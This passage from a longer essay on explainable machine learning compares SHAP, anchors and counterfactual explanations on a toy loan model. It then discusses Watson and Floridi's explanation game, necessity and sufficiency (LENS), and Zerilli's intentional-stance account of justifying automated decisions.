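where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when all the features are known or none are, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. In the loan example, learning only her income lowers the expected score by 1.75, and learning only that she has no collateral lowers it by 1.25. These sum to 3, but the total must be 2.25. The two remaining cases have equal weights, so the regression splits the excess of 0.75 equally, which gives −1.375 and −0.875 again. This procedure is Kernel SHAP.

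An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. Two features give four sets and thirty give more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or takes advantage of the model's structure. TreeSHAP, one of the variants that *GFGE* discusses, uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

### What it means not to know a feature

A model normally can't run with a feature missing, so v(S) has to fill in the unknown features somehow. There are two common ways to do it:

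observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

x_S stands for the applicant's known features, and E is an average over the population. The observational version fills in the unknown features from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. The interventional version fills them in from everybody, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Income and collateral are independent in the loan example, so both versions give the same result.

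Interventional and observational SHAP can give different values when features are correlated. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's postcode, which the formula does not use, and that all low-income applicants live in one postcode and all high-income applicants in another. Interventional SHAP gives the postcode a value of 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. In the observational version, the applicant's postcode reveals her income, so whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over the six possible orders gives income, collateral and postcode −0.75 each. Her postcode now appears to matter as much as her income, even though it has no effect on the score.

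Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar two-feature example to argue that the observational version is wrong. In their view, explaining a prediction means explaining how the values entered into the program affect its output. A clerk could type any postcode next to any income, so the explanation should consider what would happen if only one entry changed. This requires no assumptions about how income and postcode affect each other in the world.

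*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports that other researchers object to the interventional version because it can run the model on impossible combinations of features. If a postcode has no low-income residents, for example, a neural network has no training examples of them, and its output for them could be almost anything.

Chen and colleagues think that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the website LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP value. They then set the features to their average values one by one, from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because their model was linear in the log odds of default. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its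 weight times its distance from the average, w(x − μ), which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average.

Their evidence for the observational version comes from a simulation using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Averaged over many patients, the observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did, because they spread credit across each group. This would help a biologist decide which genes to test next. But the biologist could also change the model, since interventional values had a similar effect when used with a different regression that keeps correlated genes together.

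An auditor might also find the observational version useful. If a bank removes race from its data but the score still correlates closely with race through other features, observational SHAP can give race a non-zero value. Chen and colleagues point out that simpler checks would also find this correlation. But the Court of Justice says the refused applicant is entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and a value of −0.75 for a postcode that the formula doesn't contain would seem to mislead her about that procedure.

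*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third version, which fills in unknown features according to how the known ones influence them in the world. For instance, if low income prevents people from acquiring collateral, part of the effect of collateral can count as an indirect effect of income. This version requires the user to supply the causal relationships, while interventional SHAP does not.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but suggested approximating it with the interventional one, on the assumption that features are independent. In 2025 Günther and colleagues wrote that people mainly use interventional SHAP, because it is much easier to estimate, and that it is built into Kernel SHAP in the most popular Python package. The same package's tool for linear models can calculate both versions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)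 does. A feature's SHAP value is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the version used and the population that supplied the averages.

### Anchors

A list of weights does not show which other cases it applies to. LIME may find that the word "not" made a film review more positive, because the review said "not bad", and a reader may wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions A that the input satisfies and that is almost always enough, whatever the other features are, for the model to make the same prediction:

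P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and in the paper the threshold τ is 0.95. The rule's coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies it. The aim is to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough.

There are usually too many possible rules to test them all. The basic algorithm starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and tries adding each available condition. It estimates the precision of the resulting rules by running the model on samples, using most of the runs on rules that could still turn out to be the most precise. It keeps the most precise rule and repeats these steps until the samples give enough confidence that the rule's precision exceeds τ. This favours short rules, which tend to have high coverage.

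For the loan applicant, the empty rule has a precision of 0.75, because the bank refuses three of the four kinds of applicant. This is too low, but adding either "a = 0" (low income) or "b = 0" (no collateral) raises it to 1, because the bank refuses everyone who meets either condition. Each of these rules covers half of all applicants. The rule "a = 0 and b = 0" is just as precise but covers only a quarter, so either shorter rule is better.

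The bank could truthfully tell her that her low income was enough on its own for a refusal, or that her lack of collateral was. Both explanations meet the definition equally well, and the software might return either. If she hears only one, she may conclude that fixing that problem would get her the loan, but the other problem would still be enough for a refusal.

Ribeiro and colleagues also computed anchors for a model of 400 decision trees trained on LendingClub data. One was that the model would predict a bad loan if the FICO score (a common American credit score) was 649 or less. Another was that it would predict a good loan if the score was between 649 and 699 and the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000. Such a rule is easy to apply to a new case, but it holds only for the population from which the samples came. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained an image labelled "beagle" by keeping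 some patches of the dog and filling in the rest from other photographs. The image model remained over 90% confident in "beagle" for pictures that no ordinary test set would contain, such as those in which the dog had no legs or appeared to be underwater.

Alibi's *Anchors* documentation describes an open-source implementation of anchors for tables, text and images that builds on the original code. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists several practical limitations. The method has to divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It also needs a lot of sampling, and it may fail to find any rule if the model is complicated or the required precision is high.

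### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs to know what would have led to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the applicant, for example, that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives different values for some features and states what the output would have been with those values and everything else unchanged.

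Since many changes might win the loan, Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. They keep the model fixed and search for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input. The computer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. This is almost the reverse of training, in which the inputs stay fixed and the weights change.

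The distance function determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ|/MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes differ widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, and these are easier to explain to people.

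Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search produced impossible previous grades, such as 8.4 or −1.6, and set race, which the data records as 0 or 1, to values like −0.3. To keep race valid, they ran the search with race set to 0 and then to 1, and kept the closer solution. With the distance they recommend, previous grades stayed the same and the results became readable. One black student would have received an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 on the LSAT and been "white".

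That result shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students.

In the loan example, if the computer may use fractions, the nearest point with a score of 4 is roughly a = 0.91 and b = 0.58, which describes no possible applicant. If both features must be 0 or 1, high income alone scores 2, and high income with collateral scores 6. Both miss the target of 4 by two points, so the squared term is the same for both, and the distance term favours changing income alone, which would leave her refused. Günther and colleagues avoid this by looking for the smallest change that alters the decision. The only change that wins the loan is then to have both a high income and collateral.

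They also distinguish strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, so no smaller change would have worked. A weak one is any input with a different decision. In this example both are the same point, (1, 1). If the applicant knows that it is the nearest, she can infer that neither income nor collateral alone would have been enough. Otherwise she may wonder whether one of them would have been. Günther and colleagues say that the algorithms people use in practice search only near the input, and so produce weak counterfactuals.

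None of this ensures that she can make the change. The definition holds all other features constant, but a new job may change a person's income, working hours and years in her current post all at once. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data, and a typing error in one field doesn't affect the others. Their argument is less convincing when the counterfactual is meant as advice. *GFGE* covers several newer methods, including causal backtracking counterfactuals, which require explicit assumptions about what can feasibly change. Another, EECE, finds candidates by examining the leaves of the trees in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). CF-SHAP combines counterfactuals with Shapley values.

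### Why the answers differ

| Method | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the score rise with a tiny increase in each feature? | Income 2, collateral 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | How much does each feature account for the gap between her and a successful applicant? | Income −3.5, collateral −2.5 |
| LIME, without the sparsity limit | Which linear formula best imitates the model around her? | Income 2 + 3p, collateral 1 + 3p |
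| SHAP | How much does each feature account for the gap between her and the average? | Income −1.375, collateral −0.875 |
| Anchor | What was enough to guarantee a refusal? | Low income, or lack of collateral |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would win the loan? | High income and collateral together |

Every answer in the table is correct. The model is known completely, the calculations are exact, and there is no sampling error, so the answers differ only because the methods answer different questions. The four methods that produce numbers all rank income above collateral, whereas the anchors and the counterfactual treat them alike. An applicant who took the ranking as advice would raise her income first, reach a score of 2 and be refused again. The ranking is accurate, because income adds more to the score than collateral does, but she needed to know what would raise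 her score past 4.

Researchers have found that these methods also often disagree on real models, where approximation errors add to the differences in what they measure. A disagreement between two explanations is evidence that one of them is wrong only if both measure the same quantity, with the same baseline, population and kernel width.

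## What makes one explanation of a prediction better than another? Watson and Floridi's explanation game

The loan applicant with neither income nor collateral can get correct explanations of her refusal from six methods, so she can't choose among them by asking which is true. Watson and Floridi propose comparing explanations through an imaginary cooperative game. Alice wants to know why a model f gave a certain output for a certain input, and Bob does his best to help her. He succeeds if Alice can then predict for herself how f would respond to inputs near the original one, in terms that help her make her decision.

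### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

Watson and Floridi begin with Woodward's account, in which a person explains an outcome by giving a generalisation that meets three conditions. It must be at least roughly accurate, it must yield the actual outcome for the actual input, and it must correctly describe some change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. Bob's printout of the hundred-layer network meets all three, but Alice can't use it, so an explanation must also be simple. Watson and Floridi equate simplicity with what Alice finds intelligible, so a long rule is simpler for her than a short equation if she understands it better. Statisticians can instead define simplicity without reference to any person, for instance by counting a model's free parameters.

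An explanation can be accurate and simple and still fail the person who asked for it. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law prohibits discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses Alice, who is black and poor, and tells her it did so because of her finances. This is true, since the bank would have lent to her if she had been wealthy. But it would also have lent to her if she had been white, and she and the regulator would much rather know that.

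Watson and Floridi call this counterfactual eclipse. A true account of one change that would have altered the outcome hides another change that matters more to the person asking. They conclude that an explanation must also be relevant, by which they mean that it helps Alice decide what to do.

### How the players build an explanation

Alice starts by naming a contrast, the output she expected or wanted instead. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits might mistake a "1" for a "7". If Bob tells Alice that the digit contains no closed loops, he explains why the program did not answer "8" or "9", but not why it did not answer "1", which is what she wanted to know.

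She also chooses a level of abstraction, meaning the variables Bob should use to describe the system. The program works on pixels, but Alice would probably rather hear about curves and edges. She has a reason for asking, so she also lists the actions open to her and her hypotheses about why the model gave its output. She assigns a probability to each hypothesis and a utility to each action under each hypothesis. For example, an engineer testing the digit reader might be deciding whether to release it, and might suspect that it confuses the two digits when a "7" has no bar across it.

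Bob has a loss function and a class of models that are easy to explain, such as short rule lists or linear models with few terms. He also has a kernel that, like LIME's, gives more weight to inputs near the original. Without the kernel, his explanation would be global.

His most important step is to translate the variables that f uses into ones that Alice can use:

ψ: Z_f → Z_g

Z_f contains the model's original inputs and outputs, and Z_g contains the translated ones. For the digit reader, the ten outputs become two, "1" and "not 1", and patches of the image might replace pixels. A biologist might prefer groups of genes that work together to single genes. Bob can also add variables that f never uses. If Alice suspects that a bank's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, Bob needs outside data and a second model to estimate race from the features the bank records. Watson and Floridi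 admit that this puts him almost back where he started, because he is now trying to model a society, not just a program.

Bob then runs f on many inputs, translates the results and trains a simple model g on them. Alice puts w-questions to g, such as what the output would be if the digit had a bar across it, and Bob tells her the answer and the size of g's error. With enough answers she can form a model of her own, h, which predicts what g would answer. She then updates the probabilities of her hypotheses and works out which action has the highest expected utility. The players score the explanation as follows:

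| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How badly g predicts the outputs of f (lower is better) |
| Simplicity | How badly h predicts the outputs of g (lower is better) |
| Relevance | The expected utility of Alice's best action, given what she has learned (higher is better) |

If E is everything Alice has learned, c ranges over her hypotheses and a over her actions, then

relevance = max over a of Σ P(c | E) u(a, c)

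The simplicity score compares Alice's model, h, with Bob's model, g, not with f, so a good score doesn't by itself mean that she understands f. She could predict a bad explanation perfectly. But the error between g and f and the error between h and g together limit how much h can differ from f. If g agrees with f on 90% of inputs, and h agrees with g on 95% of the same inputs, then h must agree with f on at least 85%.

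### Why a model is easier to question than nature

Bob's task is far easier than explaining a disease or a recession. Watson and Floridi describe fitted models as complete, precise and forthcoming. A model is complete because only its input features can affect its output, whereas a scientist studying patients must always consider causes that nobody recorded. It is precise because the same input always gives the same output. It is forthcoming because it returns an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and with little computation.

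They allow for exceptions. Some statistical models make predictions by random sampling, so their outputs vary slightly from run to run. Completeness also does not stop proxies such as postcodes from disadvantaging one race, even when race is not an input. And a company can make its model much harder to investigate by keeping it secret. Journalists at ProPublica had to work from known predictions when they investigated COMPAS, a program that courts in several American states use to predict reoffending. Later researchers used the same data and disagreed about how far COMPAS relied on race.

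### When the players have done as well as they can

Alice can set limits on inaccuracy, complexity and irrelevance, and an explanation is satisfactory if it stays within all three. Often the players can improve one score only by worsening another. For example, Bob might make g more accurate by adding rules, but Alice might then find g harder to follow.

One explanation Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the Pareto frontier. The game does not rank these, so Alice picks whichever suits her. If none is satisfactory, she must relax her limits or start again with different inputs.

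Watson and Floridi state three conditions under which the players are almost certain to reach the frontier:

- The classes of models from which Bob draws g and Alice draws h have finite VC dimension. This is a measure of flexibility, namely the largest number of points that models in the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points in a plane but never for four, so their VC dimension is three.
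- The available data determine a single answer to every question Alice can ask about the effect of changing a variable.
- Alice is rational and updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem.

Any finite collection of explanations has a Pareto frontier, even without these conditions. The conditions ensure that the scores can be trusted. If the VC dimension is finite, the error Bob measures on a sample approaches the true error as the sample grows. The second condition is easy to meet for the model's own inputs, because Bob can run f, but it may fail for a variable he has had to add, such as race.

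They also claim that the game can finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This depends on the mapping ψ. If Bob considered every subset of p features, he would have 2^p mappings to try, which is about a million for 20 features and over a quadrillion for 50, even before he combines features into new ones. Watson and Floridi say that he must restrict the search to mappings that might interest Alice, and that the best way to do so depends on the context. The game is therefore guaranteed to be fast only after somebody has found a manageable set of variables, which may be the hardest part of explaining a model.

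### The biased bank in numbers

Suppose that half of all applicants are rich and half are white, and that the two are independent. Alice is deciding whether to sue, and is unsure whether the bank refused her because of her wealth or because of her race. Watson and Floridi give her these utilities:

| | Wealth was the reason | Race was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | −1 | 5 |
| Don't sue | 0 | 0 |

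Bob can offer a one-feature model that approves the rich or one that approves white applicants. The bank approves both poor white applicants, whom the first model rejects, and rich black applicants, whom the second rejects. Each of these groups is a quarter of the total, so both explanations have an error of 25%. They are also equally simple, because Alice can learn a rule with one condition perfectly.

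She begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Watson and Floridi stipulate that hearing either explanation raises the corresponding hypothesis to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The expected utility of suing is then

after "wealth": 0.9(−1) + 0.1(5) = −0.4

after "race": 0.1(−1) + 0.9(5) = 4.4

Not suing is always worth 0, so Alice's best action is worth 0 after "wealth" and 4.4 after "race". Since the two explanations are equally accurate and equally simple, "race" Pareto-dominates "wealth". Watson and Floridi add that if people judged explanations only by accuracy and simplicity, banks could get away with racist lending as long as the black applicants they refused had some other weakness.

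### Does the relevance score measure relevance?

This score is the utility Alice expects to get, so good news raises it even when the news does not help her choose. Watson and Floridi do not consider this objection, though their own examples suggest it.

In their introduction to decision theory, Jones is deciding whether to pack an umbrella. Packing it has a utility of 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home has a utility of −2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he thinks the chance of rain is 50%, he should pack it, and his expected utility is 0. Then he sees a forecast that puts the chance at 10%. Packing the umbrella now has an expected utility of −0.8 and leaving it has −0.2, so switching to leaving it raises his expected utility by 0.6. Yet the relevance formula gives the forecast a score of −0.2, which is lower than the 0 he expected without it. A forecast of 90% would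 score 0.8, although he would have packed the umbrella anyway.

The same thing happens at the bank. Before Bob tells her anything, Alice expects 0.5(−1) + 0.5(5) = 2 from suing, so she already intends to sue. "Race" doesn't change her decision, whereas "wealth" does. A more usual way to value information is to ask how much a person gains by acting on it instead of doing what she would otherwise have done:

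gain = (expected utility of her new choice) − (expected utility of her old choice), both given E

This is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4 for "wealth" and 4.4 − 4.4 = 0 for "race", so the ranking is reversed. The reversal depends on the numbers. Alice should sue whenever the probability of "race" is above one sixth, so if "wealth" had lowered that probability only to 0.2, she would have sued after either explanation and both gains would have been zero.

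It would be odd to conclude that the bank's evasive answer was better. Both scores depend on what Alice believes after hearing an explanation, and "wealth" has misled her. Race and wealth both made a difference, since a change in either would have got her the loan, but the table treats the hypotheses as if only one could be true. If she can win her case by showing that race made a difference, suing is worth 5, but after hearing "wealth" she stays at home and gets nothing.

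Watson and Floridi therefore seem right to prefer "race", but for a different reason from the one their score provides. Counterfactual eclipse is harmful because it leads a person to draw a false conclusion from a true statement. Bob, who can query the model, could instead score each explanation by what Alice would get if she acted on it, which is 5 for "race" and 0 for "wealth". He could also tell her that the bank approves anyone who is white or wealthy. That explanation has no error, is almost as easy to understand, and makes clear to her that race made a difference.

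### Letting the user choose the contrast

Watson and Floridi complain that no major method takes account of what the user wants to decide, and that LIME and SHAP do not let users choose what an output is contrasted with. By default, they say, both methods explain why an output differs from the average. This suits a patient who receives a rare diagnosis, but someone with an average credit score may reasonably ask why it isn't better. Contrasting every output with the average seems to imply that a normal output needs no explanation.

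The complaint fits SHAP better than LIME, because LIME's slopes do not compare the output with an average. Even for SHAP it is slightly overstated. Suppose the bank that scores applicants with f = 2a + b + 3ab has an applicant with a high income but no collateral. Her score is 2, close to the average of 2.25. SHAP gives her income a value of 1.375 and her lack of collateral a value of −1.625. These values nearly cancel, but they still describe two substantial effects.

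They do not explain, though, why she was not among the successful applicants, if that is what she wants to know. For that, we can compare her only with successful applicants, all of whom have a high income and collateral. The same formula then gives a much clearer answer. Her income gets a value of 0 and her lack of collateral a value of −4, which is the whole difference between her score and theirs.

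In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2021) proposes a general method of this kind. The user specifies a contrasting outcome and may hold some features fixed or restrict how others can vary. The software collects cases that meet these requirements and computes Shapley values relative to them. The user gets one set of numbers that summarises many counterfactuals, and doesn't have to make sense of dozens of separate examples.

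In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) illustrates the method with two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical medical data. Both want to reduce their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat less carbohydrate and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. The method compares each patient with a different set of cases, so they receive different attributions for the same prediction.

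The user still has to turn her preferences into a set of comparison cases, which may be difficult. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) objects that a Bayesian approach to Shapley values gives no concrete guidance on choosing the reference distribution, revising the utilities after seeing the results, or turning attributions into practical actions.

### Is the game too idealised, or too permissive?

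Few refused applicants could write down a utility function, and fewer still update their beliefs by Bayes's theorem. Watson and Floridi reply that scientists learn from idealisations such as frictionless planes. They also think that a real Alice would usually know what outcome she had wanted and what she might do next, and that she could start with vague answers to the other questions and refine them each round. Finally, Alice and Bob could each be a group of people working with software rather than an individual.

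This last reply creates a problem for the simplicity score. If Alice is a team with powerful computers, her model h could be a neural network that learns to imitate almost anything. Bob could then give her something close to his unreadable printout, and it would count as simple because h would predict it with little error. The score measures intelligibility only if h is a model that a person can understand, so in practice someone has to limit Alice's choice of h to such models.

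Another objection is that the game makes explanation a matter of taste, since simplicity and relevance depend on who is asking. Watson and Floridi reply that once Alice has supplied her contrast, level of abstraction, beliefs and utilities, an explanation's score is objective. They accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction may not be comparable, and they see no use in a single ideal explanation, presumably in terms of fundamental physics, that nobody could follow.

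Their reply is convincing up to a point, since something can be relative to a person without being a matter of opinion, as shoe size is. But the game doesn't combine its three scores into a single score. When one explanation is more accurate and another is simpler, Alice has to choose between them, and a company that fills in her preferences for her has considerable room to make that choice itself. Watson and Floridi also answer critics who doubt that anyone should explain opaque models at all, either because simple models could replace them or because we don't ask as much of human decision-makers.

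### Are these explanations causal?

In the game, Alice asks about cause and effect. Setting an input to a new value is an intervention, and the change in the output is its effect. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman 2026) argues that this is a mistake, because a trained model is a mathematical function and functions do not cause anything, just as adding 2 and 2 does not cause the number 4.

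Causal processes occur in the chip that runs a model, but Buijsman thinks that when we explain an output, we want to understand the function f, which could run on many different chips. He compares models with other software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification distinct from any particular run. They do so partly because a run can go wrong. If a faulty chip returns the wrong answer, we say that the machine failed to compute f, not that f has changed.

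Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's account but removes causation from it. He holds that an output depends on an input if a different input would have given a different output. Woodward requires, among other things, that an intervention on a variable override whatever normally determines that variable and affect the outcome only through it. Changing a model's input satisfies both requirements, even if we delete the word "cause" from them.

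It is harder to explain why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. Equations, unlike causes, have no direction. Some philosophers answer that an input fixes the output, while many inputs are compatible with the same output. Buijsman replies that this asymmetry disappears once we add enough detail, since a counterfactual method can return a single nearest input for a desired output. He argues instead that the direction comes from the order of processing, because every machine that runs the model has to process the input before it can produce the output.

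That solution depends on the physical runs he had set aside, which weakens the case for excluding causation. It also matters what the applicant wants explained. Why f(x) equals "refuse" is a question about a function, but if she asks why the bank refused her last Tuesday, she is asking about an event, and a faulty chip could be the correct answer.

Even if the objection is right, it barely affects the game. Bob can run the same inputs, train the same g and obtain the same scores whether or not he calls the results effects. He needs causal language in its ordinary sense only when he adds variables from outside the model, for instance to study how race influences where people live. He is then describing society, so Buijsman's argument about functions does not apply.

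### Watson's later criticisms of the field

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, keeps the causal view but asks what the causal claims are about. It is often unclear whether explanations should be faithful to the model or to the world. He mentions a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors knew such patients were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their chances. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a true explanation of the model's output, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma might send these patients home.

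Watson traces the dispute over correlated features in SHAP to this ambiguity. Like Chen and colleagues, he thinks the choice depends on the purpose, and he recommends interventional values for auditing a model and observational ones for studying the system behind it. But observational values can mislead researchers about the system. In the pneumonia records, asthma would still predict survival after we accounted for every other recorded feature, unless the records included the intensive care. Watson does say that researchers studying the system also need a causal model of it, and in this example they would have to rely mostly on that model.

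Watson also complains that most software reports no error rates for its explanations. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Watson points out that changing the width of the region a linear approximation covers can change even the sign of a feature's weight. He suggests reporting how each weight and its standard error change as the region grows. He thinks anchors do better because they guarantee a minimum precision. The explanation game is open to the same criticism. Its scores are guaranteed to become reliable as the samples grow, but Alice has to act on a finite sample, and Bob doesn't tell her how far his reported error might be from the true one.

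Finally, Watson objects that most tools deliver an explanation as a finished product, although people usually come to understand something by asking further questions. The explanation game already lets Alice ask as many w-questions as she likes. Watson found few interactive tools in 2022, and none that had become popular.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, a paper of which Floridi is also an author, propose a more precise account of what an explanation should contain. They call any condition that an input may or may not satisfy a factor. For a factor c and an outcome y,

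probability of sufficiency = P(outcome is y | c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds | outcome is y)

The probabilities are taken over a context, which is a chosen population of real or altered inputs. If the context consists of all applicants to the biased bank, with the four combinations of race and wealth equally common, the results are:

| Outcome | Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
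| Refused | Poor | 1/2 | 1 |
| Refused | Black | 1/2 | 1 |
| Refused | Poor and black | 1 | 1 |
| Approved | Wealthy | 1 | 2/3 |
| Approved | White | 1 | 2/3 |

The bank's answer, "your finances", is a factor that is necessary for refusal but not sufficient, because half of all poor applicants get the loan. To give a sufficient factor, the bank would have to mention race.

Watson and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LENS, that looks for minimal sufficient factors. A factor qualifies if its sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold and the user prefers no other factor that also reaches it. If Alice wants to know what would have led to approval, and prefers factors with one condition to factors with two, LENS should list "wealthy" and "white" as separate factors. It also reports how much of the outcome the listed factors cover together. Here they cover all of it, because every successful applicant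 is wealthy or white.

Several of the main methods measure sufficiency. An anchor's precision is the probability that its conditions are sufficient for the prediction. A counterfactual is the smallest change sufficient for a different outcome. When the output is either 0 or 1, SHAP's v(S) is the probability that the features in S are sufficient for an output of 1, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises that probability. Watson and colleagues think reporting the sufficient sets themselves is more informative than averaging over all of them.

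"Necessary" can mean more than one thing when probabilities are involved. In a talk on the paper, Watson and colleagues give the example of 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The bank approves 5 of the graduates and 10 of the others. By the definition above, a degree is not very necessary, because only a third of the successful applicants have one. But the bank also refuses four fifths of the applicants without a degree, which might suggest that a degree is quite necessary. Watson and colleagues prefer the first reading, since most successful applicants did not have one. The high refusal rate shows only that lacking a degree is nearly sufficient for a refusal. In this example, having a degree is even closer to sufficient, because the bank refuses nine tenths of graduates.

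In experiments, LENS found counterfactuals with a lower average cost than those from DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, and its explanations were more informative than SHAP's for the same number of features. But its thorough search is slow, which Watson and colleagues list as its main limitation. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that looking only for sufficient or only for necessary features can miss important ones, and that many common methods do not reliably find either kind.

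LENS, like the game, relies on the user to supply the preferences. Suppose the bank runs the software for Alice and enters an ordering that ranks changes in wealth ahead of changes in race. "Wealthy" is then the only minimal factor, and "white" is not listed. She could not tell this from the coverage figure, because the algorithm counts lower-ranked factors as covered by the ones it lists. Alice is protected from counterfactual eclipse only if she, or someone acting for her, controls the ordering.

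## When is an explanation good enough to judge a decision? Zerilli's argument from the intentional stance

In the explanation game, the best explanation for Alice depends on the purpose she states. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers only the purpose of judging whether an automated decision was justified. He argues that a fairly modest explanation is often enough for this. The explanation should present the decision as the result of beliefs and goals, much as people explain their own actions, and let people predict what the system will do in other cases. It need not be complete or faithful to how the system computes its outputs.

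Zerilli claims that people who know the relevant standards, such as those of prudent lending or fair sentencing, often need only such an explanation to tell whether the reasons for a decision are good. The explanation does not itself show that the decision is right, and people who do not know the standards cannot use it to judge the reasons. Many researchers accept that simple explanations are useful but think a fuller and more faithful one should support them. Zerilli denies that this is generally necessary.

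### How much a person can know about a model

Zerilli distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. A model is *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, though perhaps only a piece at a time. It is *tractable* if somebody could write out its computations exactly, even if nobody could understand them.

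| System | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a small linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate, such as a long list of rules or a random forest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complex, such as a deep network or a human being | Yes | No | No |

Zerilli says that linear models remain intelligible however large they grow, because they become hard to follow only through the limits of human memory and attention. He also counts random forests as intelligible, though they are not linear, so linearity can't be the whole test. In both random forests and long rule lists, a person can read one part (a tree or a rule) without reading the others.

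The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction in 1977. A Type 1 theory analyses a task systematically, while a Type 2 theory describes many processes acting at once, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". Bob's unreadable printout of a network is a Type 2 theory. In response, researchers who built neural networks in the 1980s took a pragmatic view of what counted as an explanation. They altered parts of a network to see what would happen, or looked for clusters in its patterns of activity, and worked out general principles only after the network was running. Zerilli sees many of today's post hoc methods as continuing this approach.

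### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we ignore most of the physics and rely on what the parts are for, as a child does when pressing "play" on a video recorder. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, assume it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expect it to act sensibly on them.

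Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. An opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position of the pieces. The opponent can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect the computer to play one of the top four or so. This is far easier than calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits or working through millions of lines of code, though both are possible in theory.

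The same assumption is also useful after the computer has moved. If it moved its knight because that ranked above every alternative, a competent player has what she needs to judge the move. Zerilli wants explanations of loan and parole decisions to work this way. He attributes to the machine whatever plays the role of beliefs in predicting its behaviour, without claiming that it has beliefs as people do. He leaves open whether anything inside the machine corresponds to these attributions.

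### Why reasons that suffice for people might suffice for machines

Zerilli's argument starts from the jobs that models do, such as assessing prisoners for parole in place of an official. We accept an official's reasons without asking for an account of the official's brain, so we should presume that reasons of the same kind are enough for the model. The presumption is stronger because brains and deep networks belong in the same row of the table, but some special feature of a model could still defeat it.

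He then argues that these explanations have merits of their own, one of which is brevity. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings and states that it wishes to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to preserve them. Residents would learn much more from this statement than from published scans of the members' brains during the vote, and they could dispute the belief or object to the wish.

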